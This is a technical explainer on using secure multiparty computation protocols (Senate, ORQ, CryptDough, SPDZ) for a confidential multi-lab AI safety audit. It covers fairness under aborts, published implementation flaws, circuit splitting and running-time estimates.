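Competing cloud providers may not be independent enough for the outsourced design. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest clouds, but they also develop AI models and have commercial ties to other labs. The parties could pick universities or standards bodies instead, but would then want to know whether one government could order two of them to hand over their shares. The servers also run the same program, so one security hole might let an intruder into two of them.

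With all four parties computing, A has to trust only its own machine and the software on it. The others can still draw conclusions from the result, but they can't get the table even if they all collude. This suits a small group of rivals who distrust each other. However, according to Faisal and colleagues, malicious security against a dishonest majority is generally the most resource-intensive kind. It also doesn't guarantee that the honest parties will get a result.

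### A lab that sees the result and leaves

When a protocol with malicious security detects cheating, the honest parties usually abort. This protects their data but also lets a cheater suppress the result. At the end of a Senate run, every party broadcasts its share of the random masks that hide the output. B can wait for the other shares, work out that nine severe prompts defeat all three models, and then send nothing. R, which had planned to open a joint investigation at a count of five or more, sees only an aborted run. Veldhuizen and colleagues describe such an attack on SPDZ, in which a single cheater learns the correct result and forces an abort without fear of getting caught.

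The definition of malicious security permits this, because the ideal world for such protocols lets the attacker tell T to withhold the result from the honest parties. (Senate's description of T for whole queries omits this step, although the protocol does abort when a check fails.)

If labs abort audits only after bad results, the completed audits will make the industry look safer than it is. For example, if 50 of 100 audits would have bad results and labs abort 30 of those, 20 of the 70 completed audits will have bad results, which is 29% instead of 50%.

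A protocol is fair if either every party gets the result or none does. Guaranteed output delivery is stronger, since every honest party gets the result whatever the cheaters do. Cohen and Lindell, in *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*, show the difference by adding a step to the start of a protocol that guarantees delivery. Everyone must broadcast "OK", and if anyone doesn't, all parties stop. Any party can then block the computation, but only before it has learned anything. R could accept this, because B would have to decide whether to block the computation without knowing the count.

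No protocol can be fair for every function once half the parties may cheat. This follows from a theorem in Cleve's *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) about two computers that exchange messages to agree on a random bit. At each point, each computer has a fallback bit, which it would output if the other stopped responding. The two fallback bits are independent before the first message and have to agree at the end, so at some point in between, one computer must gain an advantage over the other.

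A cheater can exploit this by checking its own fallback bit and, depending on the value, quitting at once or after one more message. For a protocol with r rounds, Cleve listed 4r + 1 simple cheaters of roughly this kind and averaged their effects. If the honest computers always agree, at least one of these cheaters can move the other side's chance of getting a particular bit away from one half by 1/(8r + 2) or more. For 100 rounds that is about 0.12 percentage points, which is small but far larger than the error a cryptographer would accept. The result extends to any number of parties, because they can be split into two halves and each half treated as one computer.

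This theorem applies to the pooled failure count, because labs that could compute a total fairly could also toss a fair coin. Each would enter a random 0 or 1, and whether the total is odd would decide the toss. The theorem does not apply to every function. Halevi, Rabin and colleagues mention that fair protocols exist for OR, which returns yes if at least one party enters yes. "Has any lab crossed the loss limit?" is an OR, so in principle the labs could compute it fairly without an honest majority, though they would need a special protocol.

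### Keeping the result away from the labs

The simplest remedy is to give the result to R alone. In the original worked sum, the labs sent their subtotals only to R, so no lab could learn the result and then withhold it from R. Halevi and colleagues point out that fairness is not an issue when only one party receives the output, and that Cleve's theorem has no consequences for such functions. Senate reveals the output to everyone, but its underlying protocol can reveal the masks to one chosen party.

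B can still abort, but it now has to decide whether to do so knowing little more than that the count can't exceed its own 80 failures.

R may still get no result. Halevi and colleagues proved that, without an honest majority, some functions have no protocol that guarantees delivery even to a single receiver. In their example, two parties each enter 1, 2 or 3, and the receiver learns the number only if the two match. A protocol that must deliver a result after one party drops out has to substitute a default for the missing input. If the receiver colludes with the party that drops out, they can time the exit so that they in effect see the answers for two different inputs, and so learn more about the honest party's number than they could from one answer. In an audit, R and B could try this against A, which is a good reason not to let R automatically restart a failed run without B's table.

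Delivery may be easier to guarantee for counts. Halevi and colleagues show that a protocol can guarantee delivery of the size of the overlap between two fixed-size sets, though not of the overlap itself. R's main query also counts an overlap, but their result is for two data owners and a receiver with no input, whereas the audit has three labs and a receiver with its own list.

Giving the output to R also means the labs have to trust R to report it accurately. The parties could address this by having f produce a cryptographic commitment to the result, which would fix the result without revealing it. Every lab would get the commitment, but only R would get the information needed to open it. R could still delay publication but couldn't publish a different number without the labs noticing.

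### Naming and penalising whoever aborts

Some protocols offer identifiable abort, meaning the honest parties learn who caused the failure. Veldhuizen and colleagues think this solves only part of the problem, because the cheater still gets the result and can keep it from the others. Identifiable abort works better when only R receives the output, because a lab that aborts then gains no information and is still recorded by name.

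The parties should check exactly what a protocol guarantees about identifying cheaters. A weaker guarantee, cheater detection, lets the honest parties identify a cheater, but they may not all identify the same one, which would be awkward in a contract dispute. SPDZ also has extensions that let outsiders verify who cheated, but they make the protocol more complex.

Once the parties can tell who aborted, they can penalize that party. Researchers have proposed tying the computation to cryptocurrencies or reputation systems. A fine may not deter a lab that expects a bad result to cost it far more. R could instead announce in advance that it will treat an unexplained abort by B like a bad result, by investigating B. B would then have little reason to abort to hide a count of nine. Machines crash, so the rule needs an exception for accidents, perhaps one repeat run after the other parties inspect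 B's logs.

If the labs insist on receiving the result too, Veldhuizen and colleagues' method gives partial protection. The parties first use SPDZ to compute the sum of the result and a secret random number b. The sum is useless to anyone who doesn't know b. They then share b so that the honest parties can recover it without the cheaters' help, as long as fewer than half of the parties cheat. This added negligible time in most of the scenarios tested. When half or more cheat, the protocol keeps SPDZ's guarantee, under which a cheater can learn the result and withhold it from the others but can't make anyone accept a false one. In an audit with four parties, the method would therefore guarantee fairness against one cheating lab but not against two working together.

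For A, B, C and R, the best choice is probably a protocol with malicious security against all but one party that gives the result to R alone, along with a published rule for aborts. Outside servers with an honest majority could provide fairness or even guaranteed delivery, but those guarantees matter less when only R receives the result, and the labs would have to trust the servers with their tables.

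### Secure protocols that turned out not to be

Everything so far assumes that the software does what the theorem describes. *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC* (Brüggemann and Schneider, 2026) shows that a single cheating party could recover secret values in Trident, Fantastic Four and Quad, three protocols designed for malicious security. It also identifies a gap in the security proof of a fourth, SWIFT, whose loosely worded specification permits an insecure version.

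In these protocols two parties can compute each message, so the recipient can compare the two versions and notice if one is false. Checking each message as it arrives would be slow, so the parties check them all in one batch just before they reveal the output.

The delay makes the attack possible. In simplified form, suppose an honest server P should send the cheater x·y + s, where x and y are secret and s is a random mask. The cheater earlier sent P a false value, so P works with x + 1 and sends (x + 1)·y + s. Later, another honest server supplies the check value, which is a hash of the correct message, x·y + s. The two messages differ by y, so the cheater can subtract possible values of y from the message it received until the hash matches. If y is a verdict in the `failed` column, there are only two values to try. The batch check then fails and the honest servers abort, but the cheater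 has already learned y.

All of these protocols came with security proofs. According to Brüggemann and Schneider, the papers described the delayed check in the text but didn't properly include it in the formal specification, and the proofs implicitly covered a slower version without it. Later protocols copied the check from earlier ones. Trident dates from 2020, so the flaw went unnoticed for about six years.

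It had also spread into working software, including ORQ and MP-SPDZ, which Brüggemann and Schneider call the most popular framework for MPC. They told the maintainers about it on January 30, 2026 and published on March 15, after the maintainers had fixed the code or added warnings. Their remedy is to run the consistency check as a small secure computation that outputs a single bit, which shows whether anything went wrong but not where. In *To Catch a Cheater*, Baum (2026) describes how ORQ adopted this fix with a modest loss of speed, and concludes that "even seemingly harmless optimizations can break privacy".

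Implementations of dishonest-majority protocols have also had flaws. In *Rushing at SPDZ*, Kyster, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) examined three implementations of SPDZ: MP-SPDZ, SCALE-MAMBA and FRESCO. In two of them, an attacker could exploit computations running in parallel to learn about the secret key used to compute the tags. That endangers the output's correctness and, in some cases, the inputs' privacy. They found other flaws in all three and judged that no open-source MPC code was ready for production use.

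MP-SPDZ's *Security Fixes* page lists more mundane bugs. One made every 64th "random" bit zero, and the developers discovered it only when it disturbed the setup of machine-learning models. Another set the tag keys for binary computations to zero, which gives every value the same tag. In a third, a wrongly set variable made the software skip a check that malicious security requires. *Is MPC Secure* used neural-network classifiers to search MPC implementations for leaks and reported confirmed vulnerabilities, two of which received entries in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws.

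Malicious security is still useful. The attack on Fantastic Four needs a server that sends false data, so even the broken version protected against servers that only snoop. But "maliciously secure" describes a protocol on paper, and a lab has to check whether the program it is about to run is maliciously secure too.

### What to ask of the software

The audit agreement should name the exact release of the platform, because a vulnerability in one release can be fixed in the next. ORQ 1.0.0 and MP-SPDZ 0.4.2 both contain the vulnerable form of Fantastic Four. Since July 2026, the full version of Brüggemann and Schneider's paper has identified the repaired releases of both.

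The parties also need a reviewer to compare the code with the proof and look for every shortcut the proof doesn't cover, not only batching. *Peeking Into the Future* reports that implementations often ignore the rule that a party must wait for a round to end before sending its next messages, which can let an attacker see some of those messages early. The labs shouldn't assume that the developers have already done this review. MP-SPDZ's *Getting Started* page describes the framework as software for benchmarking protocols, a less demanding purpose than protecting competing companies' secrets.

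Someone must also be responsible for patches. The maintainers knew about the flaw in Fantastic Four for six weeks in early 2026 before the public did, so the agreement should name a contact for confidential warnings and allow any party to postpone a run. Because a patch can't recover leaked data, the computing parties should delete their shares soon after the run so that an intruder can't collect them later.

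Finally, the parties should treat an abort as a possible leak. In the attack on Fantastic Four, the protocol aborts after the cheater has read a secret, and restarting it would give the cheater a chance to read another. Before any second run, the parties should find out why the first one failed and replace the keys.

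## Splitting the computation and planning its execution

A protocol with malicious security lets A, B, C and R compute f safely, but the time this takes depends on how they run it. The obvious way is to write f as one large circuit, a network of simple logic gates such as AND and XOR, and have all four parties evaluate every gate together. Senate, by Poddar and colleagues, splits the circuit into smaller ones, some of which only two parties run, while keeping each party fully protected against the other three.

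### One circuit for all four parties

A circuit for the main query consists mostly of comparisons between prompt IDs. With 1,000 prompts, an ID needs 10 bits, and testing whether two IDs are equal takes about 20 gates. Ordinary software could stop at the first bit that differs, but a circuit has to compare all ten because the stopping point would reveal something about the IDs.

For the same reason, a circuit can't simply drop the rows that don't match. *SMCQL* (Bater, Goel and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier platform for joint queries, in which a join returns one row for every possible pair of input rows, with dummy rows where the pair doesn't match. If A's and B's tables have 1,000 rows each, their join has a million. Joining C's table brings the total to a billion, and joining R's list of 300 brings it to 300 billion.

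Senate's join circuit is much smaller. Each party sorts its IDs beforehand, and the circuit merges the two sorted lists so that equal IDs end up next to each other. It then compares each ID with its neighbour and writes a 0 where there is no match. Merging two lists of n IDs takes roughly n × log₂(2n) compare-and-swap steps, or about 11,000 for n = 1,000. The output is only as long as one of the lists.

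But in the most efficient protocols that Poddar and colleagues knew of, total communication and computation also grow at least as fast as the square of the number of parties. If all four parties run a single circuit, C and R have to help join A's table to B's, although neither has any data in that step. A and B then have to help process C's and R's data, although the two pairs could have worked in parallel.

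### Filtering before the protocol starts

The main query needs only the rows in which `failed` is 1. A could delete the others on its own computer and enter 120 rows instead of 1,000. Bater and colleagues' planner works this way. It traces sensitive columns through the query and uses secure computation only for the smallest part that needs it. This is safe under their semi-honest threat model.

A malicious party could filter wrongly. In an example from Poddar and colleagues, a query covers flu patients, but one hospital enters its HIV patients instead and learns something about another hospital's HIV records from a later join. In an audit limited to prompts about biological weapons, A could similarly enter the IDs of cybersecurity prompts and learn from the result how B's model did on them.

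A malicious party could also filter its data inconsistently. If one part of a query selects patients aged 25 and another selects those aged 20 to 30, the second group should include everyone in the first, but a cheater can enter two unrelated groups. If f returned both the total number of failures and the number of shared severe ones, C could enter ten failures for the total, to look good, and all 60 for the shared count.

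Senate keeps local filtering but has the joint circuit check the filtered rows. This helps because checking a result usually takes less computation than producing it jointly. For example, testing whether 300 IDs are in order takes 299 comparisons, while sorting them inside a circuit takes several thousand.

Filtering also creates a new leak, because the length of A's filtered list is A's failure count. To limit this leak, each party in Senate declares an upper bound on the rows it will enter and pads its list to that length. If everyone uses a bound of 300, a merge takes about 2,800 steps instead of 11,000, and the others learn only that no lab had more than 300 failures. ORQ, Baum and Buxbaum's platform, hides even the sizes of intermediate results, so filtering inside its protocol can't shorten a table. For labs that consider even a rough failure count sensitive, a bound of 1,000 is the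 safe choice, but it gives up the savings from filtering.

### Tags that stop a party from changing a bit

To split the joint part of the query, the parties have to pass secret results from one circuit to another without anyone reading or changing them. Senate does this with authenticated bits and masked wires, two tools from a protocol that Wang, Ranellucci and Katz published in 2017.

An authenticated bit is one that its holder can't change unnoticed. Suppose A holds a bit x. B holds two random keys, a global key Δ that it uses for many bits and a local key K for this bit only. A also receives a tag

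M = K ⊕ x·Δ

where ⊕ (XOR) compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The term x·Δ is Δ if x is 1 and all zeros if x is 0.

If K = 0110, Δ = 1011 and x = 1, A's tag is 0110 ⊕ 1011 = 1101. To pretend that x is 0, A would have to present the tag 0110, which it could calculate only if it knew Δ. The tag serves the same purpose as the tags in SPDZ, but for single bits. As in SPDZ, real keys are too long to guess.

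Tagged bits are easy to XOR. If A holds two of them, A XORs the bits and their tags, B XORs its local keys, and the resulting tag is valid for the resulting bit. This works only if both tags use the same Δ.

When no single party may know a secret, the parties hold shares of it as in the worked sum, but combine them by XOR instead of addition. Each party's share carries a tag for every other party.

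### Masked wires

In a garbled circuit, the parties prepare an encrypted truth table for every gate before they enter any data. One party, the evaluator, later works through the circuit and can decrypt only one row of each table. Every wire has a random mask λ, which the parties hold in authenticated shares, so the evaluator sees only b ⊕ λ and does not learn the real bit b.

When A enters a bit, the other parties send A their shares of the mask for that bit's wire, and A announces the masked bit. At the end, the parties reveal the masks of the output wires. In the audit, they reveal these masks only to R.

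### Soldering two circuits together

Suppose A and B have joined their lists in a small circuit, and the result has to go into a larger circuit that all four parties run. Revealing the result between the two circuits would tell A and B which prompts defeat both their models. Senate instead keeps each bit masked as it passes from one circuit to the other, a technique called soldering.

Let b be a bit of the joined list, λ₁ its mask in the small circuit and λ₂ the mask on the matching input wire of the large one. A and B have b ⊕ λ₁, while the large circuit needs b ⊕ λ₂. Since XORing with the same bit twice changes nothing,

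b ⊕ λ₂ = λ₂ ⊕ λ₁ ⊕ (b ⊕ λ₁)

The parties can therefore compute the new masked bit from the old one and their shares of the two masks. For example, if b = 1, λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 1, the masked output of the small circuit is 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, and the masked input of the large circuit is 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0. Inside the large circuit, this 0 represents 0 ⊕ λ₂ = 1, the correct bit.

| Secret bit b | λ₁ | λ₂ | Masked output of the small circuit | Masked input of the large circuit |
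|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone watching sees a 1 and then a 0 in both rows of the table, so these values don't reveal whether b is 0 or 1.

The parties prepare the two circuits separately and use a new global key for each, so the tags on the shares of λ₁ and λ₂ don't combine. To fix this, B announces the difference between its old and new keys, δ = Δ ⊕ Δ′, which reveals neither key. If Δ′ is 0010, then δ is 1001. A, whose share is 1, updates its tag from 1101 to 1101 ⊕ 1001 = 0100. This is the tag A would have received under the new key, because 0110 ⊕ 0010 is also 0100.

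### Handing over to a larger group

Earlier soldering methods assumed that the same parties ran both circuits. In the audit, C and R join only for the large circuit and have no old keys for the bits that A and B pass on. If C's old key were set to zero, C would announce δ = 0 ⊕ Δ′ = Δ′, which is its new key, and anyone who knows that key can forge the tags that C checks.

In Poddar and colleagues' method, the newcomers, C and R, publish their shares of the new mask λ₂, with tags that the others check, instead of announcing a key difference. A and B each publish only the XOR of their shares of λ₁ and λ₂. If any tag is wrong, the honest parties abort.

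The new mask stays secret as long as either A or B is honest, because nobody else sees an honest party's share of it on its own. If both cheat, there is nothing left to protect, because the joined list contains only their own data.

### What a small group may compute

Soldering hides the intermediate result but doesn't guarantee that it is genuine. If A and B both cheat, they can skip their join and feed any bits into the large circuit. This is acceptable in Senate only if they could have had the same effect by entering different tables, since no protocol can prevent them from doing that.

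Poddar and colleagues therefore require small circuits to be invertible. A circuit is invertible if an efficient algorithm can, given any output, find an input that produces it or recognise that none exists. The security proof needs this algorithm because Sim, the attacker in the ideal world, has to give actual tables to the trusted outsider T. If A and B inject a made-up overlap, Sim must work out tables that would have produced it.

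Joins on equal IDs pass this test. If A and B claim that their overlap is prompts 0412 and 0413, two tables with only those failures would produce it. A cryptographic hash function fails it, because nobody can feasibly find an input for a chosen hash value, so cheaters could inject a value that Sim couldn't trace back to any table.

The large circuit also has to reject outputs that no input could have produced. *Secure Computation Systems for Confidential Data Analysis* (Poddar, 2020) sets out the rules for each database operation. Senate's compiler can check three kinds of condition: that a column's values lie within given ranges, that one column is in order, and that a column has no repeated values.

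| Operation in a small group | What the next circuit checks | An input that gives the claimed output |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, such as `failed = 1` | Every row satisfies the condition | The output itself |
| Join on equal, non-repeating IDs | No ID repeats, and earlier range limits still hold | Two tables with only the matching rows |
| Sort by one column | The column is in order | The output itself |
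| Count per group | No group appears twice; the counts can be anything | As many rows per group as the count |
| Sum per group, with no limits on the values | No group appears twice; the sums can be anything | One row per group containing the sum |
| Sum per group, with limits on the values | The compiler can't work out the check | – |
| Join on a condition other than equality | The compiler can't work out the check | – |

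For the operations in the last two rows, the compiler merges the step with the next one, repeating until all parties run the combined step. The final circuit's output needs no such check because every honest party takes part in the circuit.

One scan can test for both order and repeats by checking that every ID is larger than the one before. If A lists a prompt twice, the scan fails and the protocol aborts, which also solves the problem of duplicates in the main query.

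The checks establish only that some table could have produced A's list. A can still relabel a cybersecurity prompt as a biological one or leave out failures. The parties can prevent the relabelling by giving each category its own range of prompt IDs and using a range check to reject any ID from the wrong category.

The rule about sums affects the pooled failure rate. Ideally each lab would add up its own `failed` column and enter one number. Without limits on that column, a lab could enter 5,000 failures for 1,000 runs. If the parties require every value to be 0 or 1, Senate's compiler can no longer verify a lab's own sum, so the joint circuit has to do the addition. It would probably be simpler to have each lab count its failures and the final circuit check that no count exceeds 1,000.

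### The plan has to be a tree

Invertibility doesn't stop a cheater from entering different data in different circuits. If C's list goes into two circuits, C can enter a different version in each. Each version passes the checks, but no single list would have produced the combined result.

Senate prevents this by allowing only tree-shaped plans, in which every table and intermediate result feeds exactly one later step. If the query needs a table in two steps, the compiler merges those steps into one circuit, so C enters its list once.

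This protection applies only within a query. If R runs its two queries separately, Senate doesn't ensure that a lab enters the same table in both. Poddar and colleagues point out that the parties could combine several queries into one, though this would be somewhat slower. There is good reason to do so in the audit, because a lab could otherwise use whichever version of its table suits each question.

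### The plan for the main query

Senate's compiler turns the main query into a plan in four steps. It draws the query as a tree of database operations and moves the filters as far down as possible, so that each lab can run its own. It then works out the checks and merges any steps it can't verify. Last, it maps the remaining operations to circuits and chooses how to divide the joins among the parties. One possible plan for the audit looks like this:

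```
                    result to R
                         |
          last join and count (A, B, C, R)
               /                    \
       join (A, B)               join (C, R)
        /      \                  /      \
    A filters  B filters     C filters   R's list
```

A, B and C keep only their failures, and all four parties sort their lists and pad them to 300 entries. A and B then run one circuit while C and R run another. Suppose A and B have 35 failures in common and 20 of C's failures are on R's list. No party sees either number. Soldering carries both hidden lists into the last circuit, where all four parties find the nine prompts on both.

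The four example prompts from the joint table show how the joins work inside the computation. A's model failed on 0412, 0413 and 0414, and B's failed on 0412 and 0413, so joining their lists gives (0412, 0413, 0), with a 0 in the unused place. C's model failed on 0412, 0413 and 0414, and R's list has 0412, 0414 and 0415, so joining those two lists could give (0412, 0, 0414).

The last join needs sorted lists, but the 0 puts the second list out of order, and sorting it again would take many gates. Senate instead replaces each 0 with the nearest ID before it, which gives (0412, 0413, 0413) and (0412, 0412, 0414). These lists contain repeats, so the last circuit marks every ID with the list it came from and accepts a match only between neighbours with different marks. Prompt 0412 matches once. The two copies of 0413 come from the same list, so they don't match, and the count for these four prompts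 is 1.

Labs that ran every prompt ten times might have ten rows per ID, which breaks the rule against repeated IDs. An older remedy gives every row enough extra labels to match every possible partner. With up to ten rows per ID on each side, a list of 1,000 rows grows to 10,000. In Poddar's dissertation, each party instead replaces the repeated rows with one entry containing the ID and the number of repeats. In the audit, each lab could enter each prompt's ID and the number of failed tries.

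### What splitting saves

To compare plans, Senate uses a cost model, a formula that estimates how long each plan would take. For a plan T whose last circuit combines two branches, T₀ and T₁, the estimate is

cost(T) = max(cost(T₀), cost(T₁)) + max(solder(T₀), solder(T₁)) + offline + online

The formula takes the larger of the two branch times because the branches run in parallel. "Offline" is the time to prepare the last circuit, and "online" is the time to run it on real data.

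The offline communication takes time m·G·L, where m is the number of parties, G is the number of gates and L is the time for one unit of communication over the slowest connection. Each party first exchanges messages about every gate with the m − 1 others, which takes (m − 1)·G·L. The parties then send their encrypted gates to the evaluator, which takes another G·L.

Suppose every two-way join has g gates and all connections are equally fast, so that L is 1. Joining four tables requires three joins. Running them as one circuit for four parties takes 4 × 3g = 12g. In the split plan, the two small joins take 2g each but run in parallel, so they add only 2g to the total. The last join adds 4g, which brings the total to 6g, half that of the single circuit.

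With 16 parties, one circuit contains 15 joins and requires 16 × 15g = 240g of work. Splitting produces four rounds of joins, for groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 parties, which require 2g + 4g + 8g + 16g = 30g. The difference grows with the number of parties, m. When m is a power of two, the single circuit requires m/2 times as much work as the split plan.

The cost model also counts encryption operations, which show a similar pattern:

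| Part of the estimate | 4 parties, one circuit | 4 parties, split | 16 parties, one circuit | 16 parties, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline communication | 12g | 6g | 240g | 30g |
| Offline encryption operations | 12g | 8g | 60g | 16g |
| Online encryption operations | 9g | 4g | 225g | 26g |

These figures don't include the embedded checks, the final count or the soldering. The overhead of soldering depends on the number of bits handed over, not the number of gates, so it should be small for a join.

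The offline communication also depends on the shape of the tree. If A and B joined their lists first, then brought in C and finally R, it would come to 2g + 3g + 4g = 9g, because no two joins could run in parallel. Slow connections also affect which tree is best. Suppose A and B are in one city and C and R in another, with L equal to 1 within a city and 5 between them. Pairing A with B and C with R gives 2g + 20g = 22g, pairing A with C and B with R gives 10g + 20g = 30g, and using one circuit for everyone gives 60g. Senate measures the connections during setup, estimates this figure for each possible plan and picks the plan with the lowest.

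In tests on Senate's own circuits, the estimates were off by about 20% on average, which is accurate enough to choose between most of these plans. The comparison excluded some preparation that doesn't depend on the query and that the parties can do in advance.

For an audit with four parties, a twofold saving may not justify the added complexity. Reviewers would have to verify the soldering, the embedded checks and the compiler's rules, and they could miss a mistake, as the flaw in Fantastic Four shows. If a single circuit is feasible, it is probably the better choice for the first audit. The labs can still filter their tables locally, because the single circuit can check the filtered lists. With 16 parties, the saving would be eightfold, and the case for splitting the computation would be much stronger.

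### Queries that don't split

R might also want to know how many failures each pair of labs shares, for example 35 for A and B, 22 for A and C, and 18 for B and C. If one pair shared far more than the others, R could look for a cause, such as similar training data.

This table of overlaps uses every lab's list twice, so the plan isn't a tree. C could enter its real list in the join with A and an empty one in the join with B, hiding any similarity to B's model. Senate therefore falls back to one circuit for all the parties involved.

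With three labs, the fallback is manageable. One circuit with three joins requires 3 × 3g = 9g of offline communication, compared with 6g for three separate joins run one after another. But 16 labs form 120 pairs, and one circuit for all of them would require 16 × 120g = 1,920g. If the labs could safely run the joins in pairs, eight at a time, they would finish in 15 rounds with 30g. The consistency requirement therefore increases this query's offline communication by a factor of 64.

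Poddar and colleagues mention a similar case in which two parties' tables are combined and then joined to a third party's. Without privacy, the third party could join its table to each of the others separately. Senate doesn't allow this, because the third party could use a different table in each join.

Senate also doesn't support user-defined functions (custom code inside a query), because the compiler would have to verify that the code is invertible, which is computationally hard for arbitrary code. It lacks substring searches and regular expressions (patterns for matching text) too, though Poddar and colleagues think that substring searches and some simple patterns could be straightforward to add.

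In the audit, Senate can't search the models' answers for dangerous phrases or run a lab's own grading code, so the labs have to grade the answers beforehand and enter the verdicts.

### Splitting and neural networks

Splitting would probably also do little for the more ambitious audit, in which the models themselves run inside the protocol. This is an inference from Senate's rules, since Poddar and colleagues designed Senate for database queries and didn't test it on neural networks.

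Splitting the computation saves time by leaving parties out of steps that don't involve their data. But running B's model on R's secret prompts involves data from both B and R from the first layer, so it can't be reduced below two parties. The layers also have to be computed in order, because each uses the output of the one before it.

Testing all three models would be worse. R's prompts would go into three separate computations, one with each lab, so the plan wouldn't be a tree. R could give each lab different prompts and make one model look weaker than the others. To prevent this, Senate would have to put all three models into one circuit and have all four parties run every gate.

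Invertibility causes another problem. If B may enter any weights it likes, the computation could be invertible, because B could choose weights that always give the same answer. But R wants to test the model B has released. To check that B enters that model's weights, the circuit might compare a hash of them with a value B published earlier. Finding weights that both match the hash and produce a chosen answer should then be infeasible for anyone who doesn't already have them, so a circuit that only B and R run would no longer qualify as invertible.

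CryptDough, the platform by Faisal and colleagues, runs neural networks, including the image classifiers VGG-16 and AlexNet. It gets its speed from processing long lists of values in parallel on each party's machines. Every computing party takes part in every step. One example program classifies chest X-rays, joins the predictions to patient records, and counts the patients in each group without revealing the predictions.

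Both classifiers are tiny compared with a frontier language model, so a more realistic use of this design in the audit would be to run a small grader. The labs would run their own models as usual and enter the answers as secret inputs. The protocol would then grade all the answers by the same rule and count the failures.

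## Estimating what the computation costs

How much computation an audit needs depends mostly on what the parties run inside the protocol. Counting finished verdicts takes little, grading answers with a small model takes much more, and running the labs' own models takes even more. Researchers have published running times for all three, but each applies to a particular network, number of parties and type of attacker.

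### Joint queries, from thousands of rows to millions

Poddar and colleagues tested Senate on rented cloud machines, one per party, each with 384 GB of memory. They compared it with the same underlying protocol running each query as one large circuit. With 16 parties, Senate could find the integers common to lists of 10,000 each, while the single circuit ran out of memory at 2,000.

Poddar and colleagues also tested Senate on TPC-H, an industry-standard benchmark of 22 database queries about customers, orders and suppliers. Senate could run 13 of the multi-table queries, with 1,000 rows per party and local filters that kept a tenth of the rows. It was 3 to 145 times faster than the single circuit on 12 of them, and the single circuit ran out of memory on the other. They concluded that Senate was ready for simple queries and fairly small databases, but not for big data.

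ORQ has since run all 22 queries, on far larger tables. Baum and Buxbaum used four servers, assuming that at most one would cheat, and inputs of 5.8 million rows on average. The slowest query, which sorts data 12 times, took 42 minutes on a local network. They had to simplify some queries, for example by replacing text-pattern searches with equality tests, but an audit that only matches prompt IDs and counts verdicts needs no such searches.

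Distance between the servers adds to these times because they exchange many messages. On a simulated wide-area network with a 20-millisecond round trip, ORQ's queries took 1.2 to 6.9 times as long as on the local network. With ten times as much data on the wide-area network, one of the lighter queries took 31 minutes and the hardest took 18 hours.

ORQ's four-server protocol had let one cheating server read secrets, and fixing this changed the running times unevenly. At the smaller data size, some queries took about twice as long, while others ran up to three times faster because the new checks use the machines better. Sorting about a million rows or fewer became three to six times slower, but the time to sort 268 million rows changed by less than 1% because the number of extra checks hardly grows with the table.

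ORQ and Senate offer different security guarantees, so these figures don't show that ORQ is thousands of times more capable. Senate protects each party even if all the others conspire, while two cheating servers are enough to defeat ORQ's protocol. The two papers also used different hardware and different numbers of machines. A lab that needs Senate's guarantee can't use ORQ's times to estimate its own running time.

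CryptDough gives a better idea of how much longer a computation takes with stronger security, because Faisal and colleagues ran one program under several protocols on the same machines. The program was their chest X-ray analysis, with 64 images, 1,000 patient records and 16,000 oxygen readings. On a wide-area network, it took less than 5 minutes with semi-honest security. With malicious security, it took 18 minutes for an honest majority and just over an hour for a dishonest majority.

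The hour is an underestimate because, for dishonest-majority protocols, the paper reports only online time and omits the offline preparation. A company that answers queries all day can do that preparation overnight, but an audit that runs once has to count the time for both phases.

| Platform and computing parties | Cheating it withstands | Workload | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 4 data owners | Any three parties | Intersection of four lists of 4,096 numbers | About 30 seconds online |
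| ORQ, 4 servers | One server | 22 queries, 5.8 million rows on average | Up to 42 minutes, local network |
| ORQ, 4 servers | One server | Hardest query, 75 million rows | 18 hours, wide-area network |
| CryptDough, honest majority | Fewer than half of the servers | X-rays, records and readings | 18 minutes, wide-area network |
| CryptDough, dishonest majority | Half or more of the servers | The same | Just over 1 hour online, wide-area network |

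Newer platforms are also faster under the same assumptions. On nine queries over tables of about five million rows, CryptDough was on average 1.5 times as fast as ORQ. That comparison used only semi-honest protocols because ORQ's repair was still in progress.

### The audit's own query

R's main query counts the prompts common to four lists, so it is close to the first row of the table. Senate's join took 30 seconds for 4,096 entries. If the time scales with n × log₂(2n), the join would take about 6 seconds for lists of 1,000 and less than 2 seconds for lists of 300. These are rough estimates of online time, and connections between distant sites would add to them. Even if the estimates are a hundred times too low, the computation would finish in about ten minutes.

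At this size the parties don't need to split the query either. In Senate's tests, a single circuit could still handle lists of 1,000 integers with 16 parties, and four parties need only a twentieth as much offline communication.

If the parties prefer outside servers, ORQ's results are just as reassuring. The three evaluation tables and R's list together have 3,300 rows, while an average TPC-H input has about 1,750 times as many. The repaired protocol is least efficient on small tables, but a sixfold slowdown hardly matters for a sort this small.

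People's time will probably cost more than the machines. Baum and Buxbaum wrote their 31 test queries in a few hours, but they had built the platform and already knew what each query should compute. Programming takes much longer without ready-made operators. According to Faisal and colleagues, a single database query written from low-level operations takes about 800 lines of code, while their whole X-ray program takes about 60 lines in CryptDough's language.

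Agreeing on f will take longer still. Suppose each of the four parties assigns three people for two weeks to settle the grading rule, review the software and rehearse on invented tables. That is 960 hours of work for a computation that may take less than a minute. The parties should therefore choose the software that their reviewers find easiest to check, even if it is ten times slower than the fastest.

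### Where five years comes from

The audit needs far more computation if the labs enter their models instead of their verdicts. An early example is PUMA, a system first described in a 2023 preprint, in which three servers run a language model on secret-shared data. In the journal version, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, took less than five minutes to produce one token after an eight-token prompt.

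Suppose R wants 500-token answers from a model to each of 1,000 prompts, or 500,000 tokens in total. At five minutes per token, generating them would take 2.5 million minutes, or nearly five years.

This somewhat overstates PUMA's running time, because the five minutes include reading the prompt, which the servers do only once per answer. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) gives 164 seconds for a second token, based on PUMA's results. At that rate, the total is about 2.6 years, not counting the time to read the prompts.

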